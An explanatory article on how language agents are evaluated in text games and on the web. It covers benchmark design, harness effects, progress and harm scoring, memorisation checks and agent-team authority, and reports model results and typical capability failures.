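# Evaluating language agents in text games, on the web and in teams of equals

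## Agents, environments and equal partners

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment. It reads an observation, which describes its current situation, chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again. The environment can be a text adventure, where the agent types commands such as "get lamp", a website, where it clicks links and fills in forms, or a workspace of files. Researchers test language agents by giving them tasks in these environments and recording how many they complete or how far they get. Some tests assign a single task to two or more agents, or to an agent and a person, and the evaluator then also has to know who decides what.

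### One episode

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to success, failure or a limit on the number of steps. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a method in which the model writes short thoughts between its actions, prints several episodes of a household task in which the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop. The environment is ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent knows only through text. The opening observation lists the furniture, including six cabinets, three countertops and a sink, but mentions no knife. In one episode, the agent visits the cabinets in turn, then the drawers, and each visit returns one line of text (the first cabinet holds a bowl, the second is closed). It finds a knife on the second countertop, cleans it at the sink and puts it on the first countertop, which completes the task and ends the episode after sixteen actions.

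An agent that writes no thoughts finds the knife sooner, in two moves. It then walks to a countertop and tries to clean the knife in the sink from there. The environment returns "Nothing happens." The agent moves to another countertop, tries to pick up a second knife, gets the same message, and repeats these steps until the transcript ends. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of text-game tests that includes ALFWorld. It describes two features of the game that help explain why the agent gets stuck: the player can hold only one object at a time, and "Nothing happens" is the only error message. In another failed episode, the agent writes that it needs a clean knife, picks up the unwashed one, puts it straight on the countertop, and then repeatedly tries to put down a knife it no longer holds.

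None of this can happen with a fixed question, which the answer cannot change. An agent's actions change its environment, and some cannot be undone. *ReAct* gives an example from a mock online shop, where the instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. One agent opened the first search result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps at $85, and clicked "Buy Now". That ended the episode with a score of 0.125 out of 1. Four of the five text game collections in TALES also have what Cui and colleagues call dead states, from which the agent cannot finish the task without a reset.

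Part of the state is also hidden. In *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas treat a text game as a partially observed Markov decision process. Each action moves the environment from one state to another with a certain probability. The agent never sees the state itself, only an observation that a separate function selects based on the state and the last command. In their example, a player reads that a room has a toaster, a sink, a fridge and an oven. The room is probably a kitchen, but no text confirms this, and utility rooms have fridges too.

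Errors also affect later play. A player who reaches a dark passage without the lantern has to go back for it, and Osborne and colleagues point out that the way back gets harder the further the player has come. Keeping a complete record does not solve the problem. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents the full history of each game, sometimes more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and the agents still acted as if they had picked up items that they had not. In the game *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and could not get down, although they only had to reverse their route up.

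### What a score counts

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the whole task. For the knife episodes above, it is one in three. This rate counts both failures the same, which is a general limit of checks on the final state. As *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) points out, such checks show whether an agent succeeded but not how far it advanced.

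A progress score gives partial credit. Phan and colleagues labelled checkpoints in 25 classic text adventures, one for each puzzle or milestone that a player must pass to finish. An agent's progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it has completed at any point in the run, and the benchmark score is the average over all the games:

average progress = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

where P₁ is the percentage for the first game and N is the number of games.

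The choice of milestones can greatly affect an agent's score. Suppose an evaluator sets four milestones for the knife task, which are finding the knife, taking it, cleaning it and placing it. The agent that never reached the sink earns 50%, and the agent that put down an unwashed knife earns 75%, although its plan left out the cleaning. If placing the knife counts only once the knife is clean, both earn 50%. A game's built-in points present the same problem. *Playing With AI* (2026), a test of chatbots on the 1977 adventure *Zork*, uses the game's 350 points as a rough sign of progress. Phan and colleagues consider such points a weak proxy, since game designers often awarded them for exploration or to encourage replay.

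*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reviews results from GameWorld, a benchmark that reports both success and progress, and finds that agents often advance toward the objective without reaching it. A progress score alone would overstate their usefulness to anyone who needs the task finished.

### The harness

A language model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. In *Playing With AI*, the harness was a script that passed the game's output to the model and the model's commands back to the game. A run ended when the player died, or when the model gave up, finished the game or ran out of moves. Most harnesses do more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list the choices behind any agent score: what goes into the model's context,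 how it calls tools, how the software parses its output, when to retry, when to summarise the history and when to stop.

The last of these, the step limit, can change a result greatly. Jericho, the hardest part of TALES, consists of 54 games that people wrote for human players. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 24.9% of the available points there within 100 steps and 66.9% within 500, so a Jericho score means little without its step limit.

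An agent's score also depends on how the harness reads the model's output, so it does not measure the model's ability alone. The TALES harness passes whatever the model writes straight to the game. Several of Anthropic's Claude models wrote a command and then an imagined continuation of the game, with invented observations that they later treated as fact. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of 1,100 responses from Claude Opus 4.8. Its average score on matched games was 5.3%, against 38.9% when it submitted each command through a separate tool. Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needs the tool.

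Researchers disagree about how much the harness usually contributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, it often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model does. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under one standard harness, while a change of harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports large effects from both the model and the harness. In one harness, switching to a newer Claude model raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, while a different harness raised GPT-4o's score from 23.2% to 38.8%.

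Nearly all such comparisons rest on single runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) added the missing control by running seven models in three coding harnesses and then rerunning the same set-ups unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did simply rerunning the same set-up. The remaining effects were specific to particular pairings of model and harness, and they differed in direction. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model.

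*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most dramatic example of a pairing effect. Of 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 and GPT-6 Astra completed 31 in a harness called OpenHands. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could well be luck, since Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects even a twelve-point difference only about half the time. Its nineteen-task deficit in PI is much harder to put down to chance. Part of the explanation is that PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, while GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. Without a limit, a command that never returns leaves the run hanging. The safest reading is that a score measures a model and a harness together, and that a ranking of models holds for the harness in which they were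 tested.

### Who counts as an equal partner

When an evaluation has more than one participant, the evaluator also has to describe their relationship. Equal partners share a goal and have the same authority, which is whatever the rules allow a participant to decide, block or impose. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) shows how small the difference between a superior and a peer can be. It compares two teams with the same roles, prompts, tools, models and data. In the hierarchical team, a manager agent can reject a worker's output and require a revision, up to twice in a run. In the flat team, that agent still routes the work forward but may only comment, so it coordinates the workers as a peer.

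Authority, information and ability are separate, and a team can be equal in one and unequal in the others. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same maze, each with about half the cells hidden, and required both to agree on a move before it took effect. The agents had equal authority but different information. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) studies teams of different models that have no preset roles but are unequal in ability. Those teams failed to make use of their expert even when they knew which member it was.

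Partners with equal authority can still have very unequal influence. The maze study has evidence for this. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if the weaker model did, on a partial-credit scale where 1 is a solved maze. Both models had the same veto in both orders. In an example that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 spoke second and partly copied the weaker model's loose way of describing the maze. This gap between authority and influence is a reason to define equal partners by authority alone. An evaluator can determine authority from the rules before the episode starts, and then measure whether partners with equal authority also have equal influence.

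The two maze agents are equal partners because neither can move without the other. This is true both when they are copies of one model and when o3 is paired with GPT-4.1 mini.

A team in which a lead agent can assign work to helpers and send it back is not a partnership of equals, even if every member has the same model and the same files. It would become one if the lead could no longer compel the helpers.

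For the same reason, a user and an assistant are not equal partners, even though the assistant may know more and work faster. The user sets the goal and can overrule or stop the assistant, which has no matching power over the user. Davidson and colleagues observe that research on collaboration with language models has mostly concerned this "helpful assistant" role, and that it is unclear how much of that progress carries over to agents working with each other. A person and an agent can still be equal partners if the rules give them the same powers, such as a veto each.

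Several copies of a model that vote on one answer would count as equal partners if equal authority were the only test, since each has one vote. But each copy does the whole task by itself, and a count of the votes then selects the answer. No copy can block, correct or inform another during the work, so they make no joint decision. They are better thought of as repeated solo attempts with a rule for choosing among them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* similarly describes a system that merges the outputs of several models as closer to ensembling (pooling separate predictions) than to deliberation. Models that read each other's answers and argue before voting are equal partners, even if they are copies of the same model.

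### Three questions for the evaluator

In any set-up, the evaluator has to establish what happened in the environment and cannot rely on the agent's own account. Li and colleagues found that many failures came at the very end of a run, when the agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. The evaluator also has to say how certain the score is, including whether the same model in the same harness would earn it again. For a team, the evaluator must also measure how working together changed the result compared with a solo baseline, in which one agent does the whole task. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on their mazes, and almost all of them did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

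## Choosing, running and scoring a text game

A text game tests whether an agent can learn how a small world works by typing commands and reading the replies. The agent has to find out which commands the game accepts, remember where it left things, and sometimes carry an object for a long time before it becomes useful. Games differ in how much of this they require. Tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, can be solved in about six commands, while some commercial adventures of the 1980s can take a human player more than 30 hours. An agent can do very well on one kind and badly on the other, so what a score means depends largely on the game.

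### From generated kitchens to *Zork*

TextWorld (2018) generates text games for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by letting it try actions and using a reward to strengthen the ones that worked. It also controls the games' difficulty. In the cooking games that Cui and colleagues took from it for TALES, the player follows a recipe. The easiest game has one location and one ingredient and takes 7 moves, while the hardest has 12 locations and three ingredients and takes 44.

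ALFWorld (2021) moved to household chores, and ScienceWorld (2022) to elementary school science. ALFWorld gives one point for completing the task and none for intermediate steps. ScienceWorld sets experiments but leaves the method open, so a player who has to heat something can use the kitchen oven or the blast furnace in the workshop. It accepts 26 kinds of command, twice as many as ALFWorld, and an average solution takes about 42 moves.

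Jericho (2020) is an interface that lets software play text adventures written for human players, including *Zork I*. Some of the Jericho games in TALES end within 17 moves, while others need more than 500. Their stories also vary, from an office worker's morning to Lovecraftian horror, so the conventions an agent learns in one game may not hold in the next.

TALES combines these four collections with TextWorldExpress, a much faster version of TextWorld that is stricter about wording, for a total of 122 games. Cui and colleagues chose them because they demand four kinds of reasoning. Spatial reasoning is finding a route, including the route back. Deductive reasoning applies general knowledge, for example that knives are usually kept in the kitchen. Inductive reasoning works out a game's rules from what happens in it, such as ALFWorld's rule that the player can hold only one object. Grounded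 reasoning is acting on the facts that matter now, so an agent should not try to pick up a lamp two rooms away. TALES does not score the four separately. Doing so would be hard because some failures are ambiguous, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent that tries to walk between two unconnected rooms may have planned a bad route or lost track of where it was.

The simplest game in TALES, a version of Simon Says, may be the most useful part of the suite for someone starting an evaluation. In the harder mode, the opening text lists every command the agent will need. The agent earns a point for each command it repeats in order, and a mistake restarts the game. The game requires no exploration or puzzle-solving, yet scores on it correlated strongly with progress in the rest of the suite (r = 0.83). Cui and colleagues kept only models that reached 90% on it. Other evaluators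 can filter models in the same way, since a model that cannot follow a solution it has been given is unlikely to find one in a game 500 moves long.

In the original 2025 results, the best reasoning models scored 100% on TextWorld and 83.3% on ALFWorld but only 13.4% on Jericho, with a limit of 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% on Jericho under the same limit. Both Jericho scores look worse than they are, because following a perfect walkthrough for 100 steps earns only 57% of the points.

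Other suites are useful for different questions. BALROG (2024) tests language models and vision-language models on games. Cui and colleagues object that it gives agents important information about each environment that they would otherwise have to discover. This is a drawback if the evaluator wants to measure discovery, but much less of one for measuring planning with known rules. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses six popular video games and a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning. The evaluator can switch each module on or off to see what it adds to the score.

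### How TextQuests runs a game

Phan and colleagues built TextQuests from 25 games by Infocom, which pioneered the genre. The games include the three *Zork* games, *Wishbringer* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. On each turn, the model receives every observation and command so far, along with the brief reasoning it gave for each command. It replies with brief reasoning and one new command. The harness passes the command to the game, adds the result to the history and discards any longer "thinking" the model produced separately.

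A session ends when the agent finishes the game or reaches 500 steps. The model rereads the history on every turn, so one pass through the 25 games uses roughly half a billion input tokens. Caching lets a provider reuse its work on text the model has already processed. It covers more than nine tenths of those tokens, which keeps the test affordable.

TextQuests gives the agent no notepad, map or summary because Phan and colleagues wanted the score to reflect the model itself. They contrast this set-up with demonstrations in which models played *Pokémon* with pathfinding tools and external notes. TextQuests still has a harness, and the choice to keep everything in context favours models that handle long inputs well, but the harness is simple enough for others to rebuild.

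Each model plays the games once without clues and once with them. The clues are the official InvisiClues, hint booklets that Infocom sold to stuck players, and the harness puts each booklet's full text into the model's context. The hints stop short of a walkthrough. For the control panel at the dam in *Zork I*, they reveal that the bolt turns, that turning it takes a wrench and that the player must first activate the panel. The agent still has to find the wrench and work out how to activate the panel, with help from further hints. In both settings, the agent also gets the text of the "feelies", printed items from the game's box that sometimes held information a player needed.

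The environment also saves the game after every command, and the agent can return to any earlier position by typing "restore" and a step number. Human players used saved games in much the same way, because one wrong move can make a game in this genre unwinnable. The history stays in context after a restore, so the agent keeps what it learned on the abandoned path. After 500 steps, this feature improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10%, and those of the weaker Grok 3 Mini by 6%.

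### Counting checkpoints

*Zork I* awards points for finding treasures, putting them in a trophy case and getting to places that are hard to reach, so an agent can collect points by wandering. In other Infocom games the points and the ending are almost unrelated. The detective story *The Witness* has as many as 30 endings, and a player can complete either it or *Moonmist* without coming near the maximum score. The TextQuests checkpoints avoid this problem, and an agent keeps the highest share of checkpoints it has reached.

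Suppose a game has 20 checkpoints, and an agent has passed 9 of them by step 310. It suspects that it has used up an object it will need later, so it restores the position from step 180, when it had passed 6. It plays on to step 500 and ends with 8. Its progress is:

P = 9 / 20 = 45%

Counting only the final position would give 8 / 20, or 40%. Taking the maximum means the agent loses nothing by backtracking, which is sensible in a test that offers a restore command. But it can also reward a dead end. If the object really was gone, the agent could never have finished from its position at step 310, yet it keeps the 45%.

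If the same agent completes a second game and gets 5% in a third, its average is (45 + 100 + 5) / 3 = 50%, though it did not score 50% in any of them. The full benchmark has 25 equally weighted games, so reaching one more checkpoint in the 20-checkpoint game would raise the overall score by 0.2 percentage points.

*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*, by Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, instead counts only the goals that still hold on the last turn of its household game, in which an agent delivers three objects to their places. An agent that puts the plant on the table and later carries it away gets no credit for it. This rule suits a delivery task, since the point is to have the plant on the table at the end. The maximum score is better suited to adventure games, where solving a puzzle is progress even if the agent later loses points.

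### The August 2025 results

Phan and colleagues published a summary of their results on 12 August 2025, five days after the release of GPT-5. These are some of the scores, all with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Progress, no clues (%) | Progress, with clues (%) | Games finished with clues | Harm, no clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 5 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 | 19.1 |
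| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 3 | 30.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 3 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 15.1 | 29.8 | 1 | 16.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.4 |

No model finished a single game without clues. With clues, GPT-5 finished five, and its average progress was 71.2%, so it got about 64% of the way through the other twenty on average. Models can also rank differently on progress than on completion. With clues, GPT-4.1 got further on average than Qwen 3 Thinking, but of the two, only Qwen finished a game.

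The clues raised every score, but by different amounts. Without them, o3 was almost eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with them the two were level. Gemini was apparently much better at using hints than at finding things out for itself. Llama 4 Scout barely benefited. The two columns are best read as separate tests, one of discovery and one of applying a long, cryptic document to a changing situation. Each score comes from a single pass through the games, so a difference of a point or two between models is only weak evidence that one is better.

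### The harm score

TextQuests reports harm separately from progress. It uses annotations from an earlier project, in which Hendrycks and others marked harmful actions in the games and rated how harmful each one was. They rated each action *pro tanto*, that is, by itself, even if something else in the story might justify it. An agent's harm in one game is the sum of the ratings of its harmful actions, and the benchmark figure is the average over the games, as it is for progress.

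A sum like this keeps growing as long as the agent plays. When Phan and colleagues extended the sessions without clues from 500 to 800 steps, GPT-5's harm rose from 17.2 to 26.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 15.9 to 39.8. They recommend dividing the sum by the number of steps when sessions differ in length. GPT-5's harm per hundred steps barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.3, while Gemini's rose from 3.2 to 5.0. The extra steps brought Gemini only 2.2 points of progress.

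An agent has to get somewhere in a game before it can do much damage, and dividing by steps does not correct for this. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest harm in the table but also the least progress, so it would be odd to call it the best behaved. It is fairer to compare models that got equally far. Grok 4 and o3 both made about 31% progress without clues, but Grok 4's harm was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. The problem also matters outside the benchmark, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Phan and colleagues work, uses the harm score in the Risk Index on its public dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests, and a lower number ranks as safer.

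### Later results

Two tests from early 2026 suggested that little had changed. *Playing With AI* ran chatbots through *Zork I* forty times, with up to 500 moves each. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, earned about 75 of the 350 points, and the models averaged below 10%. In April, Aiken (2026) gave a range of models 500 turns at the same game in *zork-bench*. Most collected a couple of treasures and discovered fewer than half the rooms.

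Aiken also had people play using the same software. Newcomers to *Zork* who played for an hour did about as well as the models, except Claude Sonnet, which got further. Aiken gives this human baseline little weight, and it is weak because an hour is very little time for an Infocom game and is not obviously equivalent to the models' 500 turns. The gap between human and model is much wider in *AgentOdyssey* (2026), which generates new text worlds. Its human player scored 9 on the main quest, while GPT-5 with a retrieval memory scored 1.

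Newer models have overtaken most of this. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.9% of game points on Jericho within 500 steps. That score can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 37.8% on TextQuests, which uses different games and a different measure, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of many 2025 papers that adventures written for people are beyond language agents. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports a smaller result that also counts against that conclusion. The game is a ten-room dungeon written in April 2026 as a private benchmark, and its developer expected the main puzzle to remain unsolved for a long time. A crank in one room turns another room two doors away, and the player has to infer this from a grinding noise and a diagram. Claude Opus 5 completed the dungeon about four months after it was written, taking 76 turns where a perfect player needs 48.

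### Choices that move a score

*Commands.* TALES and TextQuests let the agent type anything. The Jericho interface can also supply a list of the commands that would currently have an effect, and some researchers use such lists. The prompt in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells the agent to choose only from the actions supplied and warns that anything else will fail. A list spares the agent the often uninteresting work of guessing whether the game accepts "take lamp" or "pick up lamp", but it can also give away puzzles. In one noisy cavern in *Zork I*, the solution is to type "echo", and most players would notice it on a list of a dozen commands. Scores obtained with a list are therefore not comparable to scores obtained without one.

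*Output format.* Jordan and colleagues end an episode if the model breaks the required format or fails to finish within 50 turns. Their ranking multiplies the share of episodes in which all goals were met at the end by the share that finished properly. Llama 3.1 405B met all its goals slightly more often than the smaller 70B version, in 44.5% of episodes against 43.8%. But it finished only 71.1% of its episodes properly, against 94.5%, so its final score was 31.7, compared with 41.4 for the smaller model. Someone who saw only the ranking might conclude that the larger model was worse at household tasks.

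*Memory aids.* In zork-bench, the agent plays with no map, with a map it draws as it goes, or with a complete map from the start. Agents that drew their own maps all explored at about the same rate. Agents given the complete map explored at widely different rates, perhaps, as Aiken suggests, because the map takes up so much of the context. Kimi K2.5 did equally well in all three settings. Evaluators evidently can't correct for a map by subtracting a fixed amount from every agent's score.

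How much of the model's reasoning the harness keeps also matters. Cui and colleagues discarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking after every step and found that its reasoning sometimes contradicted itself from one step to the next. In the ten-room dungeon, Claude Opus 5 had a map, a list of hypotheses that it had to update every turn, and a diagram of causes and effects. The author was still adjusting this harness the night before the successful run.

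*Instructions and clues.* In *Playing With AI*, giving models the *Zork I* manual made no measurable difference, whereas in TextQuests the InvisiClues nearly doubled GPT-5's progress. This is likely because the manual explains how to move, fight and phrase commands, which the models mostly knew already, while the clue booklet gives hints for specific puzzles.

*Step limit.* Phan and colleagues chose a limit of 500 steps because they saw minimal gains beyond that. With 300 more steps and no clues, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points, but GPT-5 mini rose from 15.9% to 21.1%, an increase of about a third that is not obviously minimal. A model that keeps making progress late in a game loses most from a low limit, so an evaluator should plot progress against steps and check whether the curve has flattened.

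A low turn limit can still be a reasonable way to save resources. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* proposes counting how many achievements a model reaches within a small number of turns or, in a linear game, how often it gets past a chosen point over several runs. This is a hard test, according to the post, since even skilled human players like to stop and look around.

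*Number of attempts.* *Meta-TTL* (2026) gave an agent six attempts of 50 steps at the Jericho game *Balances*. Between attempts, another model read the record and rewrote a numbered list of commands for the next attempt. The scores were 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The 10 is the score of an agent new to the game, and the 25 is the score of an agent following instructions drawn from five earlier attempts. Both are useful, but reporting only the 25 would mislead. Carry-over can also happen by accident. The chatbots in *Playing With AI* could look at their previous chats while they played. They did not seem to learn from them, but an evaluator who wants independent runs should turn that access off.

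### Have the models read the walkthrough?

Infocom's games are more than forty years old, and solutions to them are easy to find online. A model that has memorised the solution to *Zork I* could score well without exploring or reasoning. There is good evidence that models remember parts of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mentioned *Zork* in its thinking during TALES, so Cui and colleagues suspected that models had been trained on transcripts of the game. In *Playing With AI*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the maze "has a specific solution" as it entered. TextQuests even gives the model the game's name at the start.

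The usual reply to concerns about memorisation, made by Cui and colleagues among others, is that the models have read the walkthrough and play badly anyway. Aiken finds it remarkable that they do badly at a game with so many published solutions. One explanation, proposed in the discussion under the ten-room dungeon post, is that it is hard to turn a description of someone else's play into one's own next command. The reply was convincing when scores were low, but it does not help with a model that earns two thirds of the points, because memory might explain part of that score. As models improve, evaluators have more reason to test for memorisation than they did in 2025.

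The quickest way to check whether a model has memorized a game is to ask it. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark of visual games, shows models screenshots and records how often they can name the game and describe its rules. The same questions work with the opening of a text adventure. A model that cannot name the game may still have memorized parts of it, so a wrong answer makes memorization seem less likely but does not rule it out.

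Transcripts offer better evidence of recall. A player who reaches the noisy cavern in *Zork I* for the first time should need to experiment. Aiken points out that a model that types "echo" immediately on entering has recalled the answer. An evaluator can look for other solutions that the agent enters before it has seen anything to suggest them.

The strongest way to check whether a model has memorised an existing game is to change the game. The zork-bench harness can replace the game's facts, so that the jewelled egg in a tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. Moving the treasure breaks part of a memorised route, which new names alone would leave intact. If a model scores much lower on the altered version, much of its original score came from memory, provided the puzzles are about as hard as before. Aiken described the method in April and left the results to a later post.

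The remaining option is a game that nobody has seen, which is why the ten-room dungeon was unpublished. After Claude Opus 5 solved it, the author checked whether hints or solutions had leaked between parts of the harness, and then read the record of play. The agent had formed three wrong theories about how to use a magnifying glass and spent seven turns on failed attempts before it worked out the correct use. The author found this reassuring and would have distrusted a perfect first try. However, one successful run through ten rooms is little evidence of how an agent would perform in a game the size of *Zork*.

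Generated games can supply more material. *AgentOdyssey* adds a quiz about the game world, which the agent takes before and after playing. GPT-5 with retrieval answered 32.2% of the questions correctly before playing and 48.7% afterwards. The first score reflects guesswork and general knowledge, so only the 16.5-point rise can come from play. *EMemBench* (2026) generates its memory questions from each agent's own play, but still cannot rule out that models will learn the templates behind the questions. Models could also learn the patterns of a fixed game generator.

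### How agents fail

Losing track of objects is one of the most common failures. In one TextQuests session of *Zork I*, the agent confidently reported that it had left a matchbook in the Studio, when it had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In ScienceWorld, Cui and colleagues saw agents fail to pick up an object because they phrased the command wrongly, then leave without trying again. The mistake shows only later, when the agent tries to use the missing object.

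Agents also have trouble retracing their steps. Besides the cliff in *Wishbringer*, Phan and colleagues report that all the leading models of the time struggled with the maze in *Zork I*, where every passage has the same description. A traditional solution is to drop objects as markers. Claude Opus 4.5 tried this in *Playing With AI*, but in one run it used its lantern as a marker and later walked into a dark area with no light. *Playing With AI* objects that the chatbot didn't need markers, since it could have retraced its steps from the chat history. That is a little harsh, because a history of moves does not show which of several identical rooms the player is in, though using the lantern as a marker is harder to defend.

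Repetition uses up the most steps. ChatGPT 5.2 went back several times to a mailbox it had already emptied, and entered long series of similar commands without making progress. It never gave up, so its games were long and its scores low. Only Claude used the option to stop when it was stuck in a loop. Some agents in TALES kept trying to open a door in *Zork I* after they had found another way in. DeepSeek in zork-bench mostly made up the game's responses, so it never really played the game. The evaluator has to read the transcript to distinguish this from failure at the puzzles, because either could produce a score near zero.

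*BenchTrace* (2026) provides labels for doing this systematically. It marks the stretches of a 110-step Jericho session in which the agent did badly and assigns each a cause, such as malformed commands, loops, needlessly long routes, untried exits, or ignoring explicit negative feedback. It defines a loop as repeating the same action in the same place without progress. The progress condition is important because repetition can be part of solving a puzzle. In the ten-room dungeon, Claude Opus 5 walked back and forth between the same few rooms, turning the crank and checking what had changed. Its first two theories were wrong, but on the way back from testing the second, it noticed that a passage to the north had opened, and from that it worked out what the crank did. A program that only counted repeated visits would have marked those turns as a failure.

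## Choosing a web environment

An evaluator can restart, save or change a text game. Real websites are harder to control because they belong to someone else. Researchers either build small artificial pages, record real pages, run working copies of real sites, or give up control and test the agent on the live web. The choice determines which mistakes a test can detect.

### One order in four kinds of test

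Suppose the agent has to find the best-rated ergonomic chair in an online shop and order it.

MiniWoB++ (2018) consists of small artificial pages, each with one short job, such as clicking a named button or picking a date. It has no shop, so it could test only fragments of the order, such as whether the agent can choose "4 stars and up" from a menu. A failure is easy to diagnose because the page contains almost nothing else. A success shows that the agent can operate a control, but not that it would find that control on a crowded page. Researchers still use the test. In spring 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 74.7%, on Wizwand's *Web-based Interaction on MiniWoB*, a page that collects published results.

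WebShop (2022), where *ReAct*'s agent bought the wrong banana chips, is a simulated shop with real product data from Amazon. The agent can search, open products, select options and click "Buy Now", and a program compares the purchase with the features and price in the instruction. If the instruction asked for an ergonomic chair in a particular colour, the program would detect that a dining chair was wrong and give partial credit for an ergonomic chair in another colour. The shop has no accounts, basket or delivery address, so the test can't show whether the agent would get through a checkout. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniWoB++ and WebShop as interactive, but lacking a realistic environment and varied tasks.

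Mind2Web (2023) uses real web pages recorded while people carried out tasks on them. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its size as 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. In the chair example, the person might have typed "ergonomic chair" into the search box, sorted the results by rating and opened the first one. The agent sees each saved page and predicts what the person did next. This tests whether it can pick the right element on a cluttered page, across far more sites than anyone could copy. But an agent that opens the furniture menu instead of using the search box is marked wrong on that step, even though the menu leads to the same chair. The next recorded page appears whatever the agent chose, so the agent never has to notice a mistake or recover from one, and it never places an order.

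WebArena lets the agent place an order. Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, picked the four most common kinds of site, and built a working copy of each: a shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab, and the administration pages of an online store. They added a map and a copy of Wikipedia. In the shop, the agent can search, browse by category, and backtrack after a mistake. A checker can then look for the order in the shop's records, regardless of the route the agent took.

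WebArena has 812 tasks, some of which involve several sites. In one, the agent plans a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums by finding them on Wikipedia, locating them on the map and writing the route into a file on GitLab. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number for a shop that does not list one, and the agent passes by reporting that the task can't be done. WebArena cannot test whether an agent that masters its shopping site could also use a different one.

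Later benchmarks extended the copies in different directions. VisualWebArena (2024) has 910 tasks that depend on images, such as ordering the chair shown in a photograph. WorkArena (2024) runs on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for internal requests, where an employee might order the chair from a company catalogue. WorkArena has 19,912 variants of 33 task templates, and WorkArena++ combines such steps into 682 longer tasks. The longer tasks are much harder. Gemini 3 Pro completed 79.7% of the basic tasks (Wizwand's *Enterprise Interface Task Completion on WorkArena L1*) but only 41.6% of those at the next level up (Wizwand's *Enterprise Interface Task Completion on WorkArena++ L2*).

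*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the widest set of human-written tasks on copied sites, with 300 tasks in 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. The applications often do similar jobs in different ways. For example, two store files but organise folders and permissions differently, so an agent that can use one may still fail in the other. In 96 tasks, the agent has to work across applications, for instance by reading a support ticket in one and summarising it on a page in another.

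Live sites provide the most realistic test, since the agent meets pop-up windows, real stock and changing ratings, as a customer would. WebVoyager (2024) covers 15 live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites and is built partly from Mind2Web tasks. Because ratings change, a fixed answer key is little use for a task such as finding the best-rated chair. The evaluator can't query the shop's database either, so people or a judge model have to decide from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. To avoid buying anything, the evaluator also has to end shopping tasks at the checkout, which makes live sites the least able to show whether an agent can complete a purchase.

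### What the agent sees and what it can do

WebArena always gives the agent the page's address and its open tabs. The evaluator chooses how to present the page itself.

The page code is the most complete description of a page, but it is long, and most of it concerns layout. The accessibility tree, which browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users, is shorter. It lists the elements that matter for display, each with its role (such as a link or a button), its text and its properties. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it.

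The tree includes a product's name and price but not what its picture shows, so an agent that has only the tree cannot match a chair to a photograph. The tree's usefulness also depends on how well the site is built, because a button drawn as an icon may appear in the tree with no name. A screenshot includes the picture and the icon, but the agent has to read small text and work out where to click.

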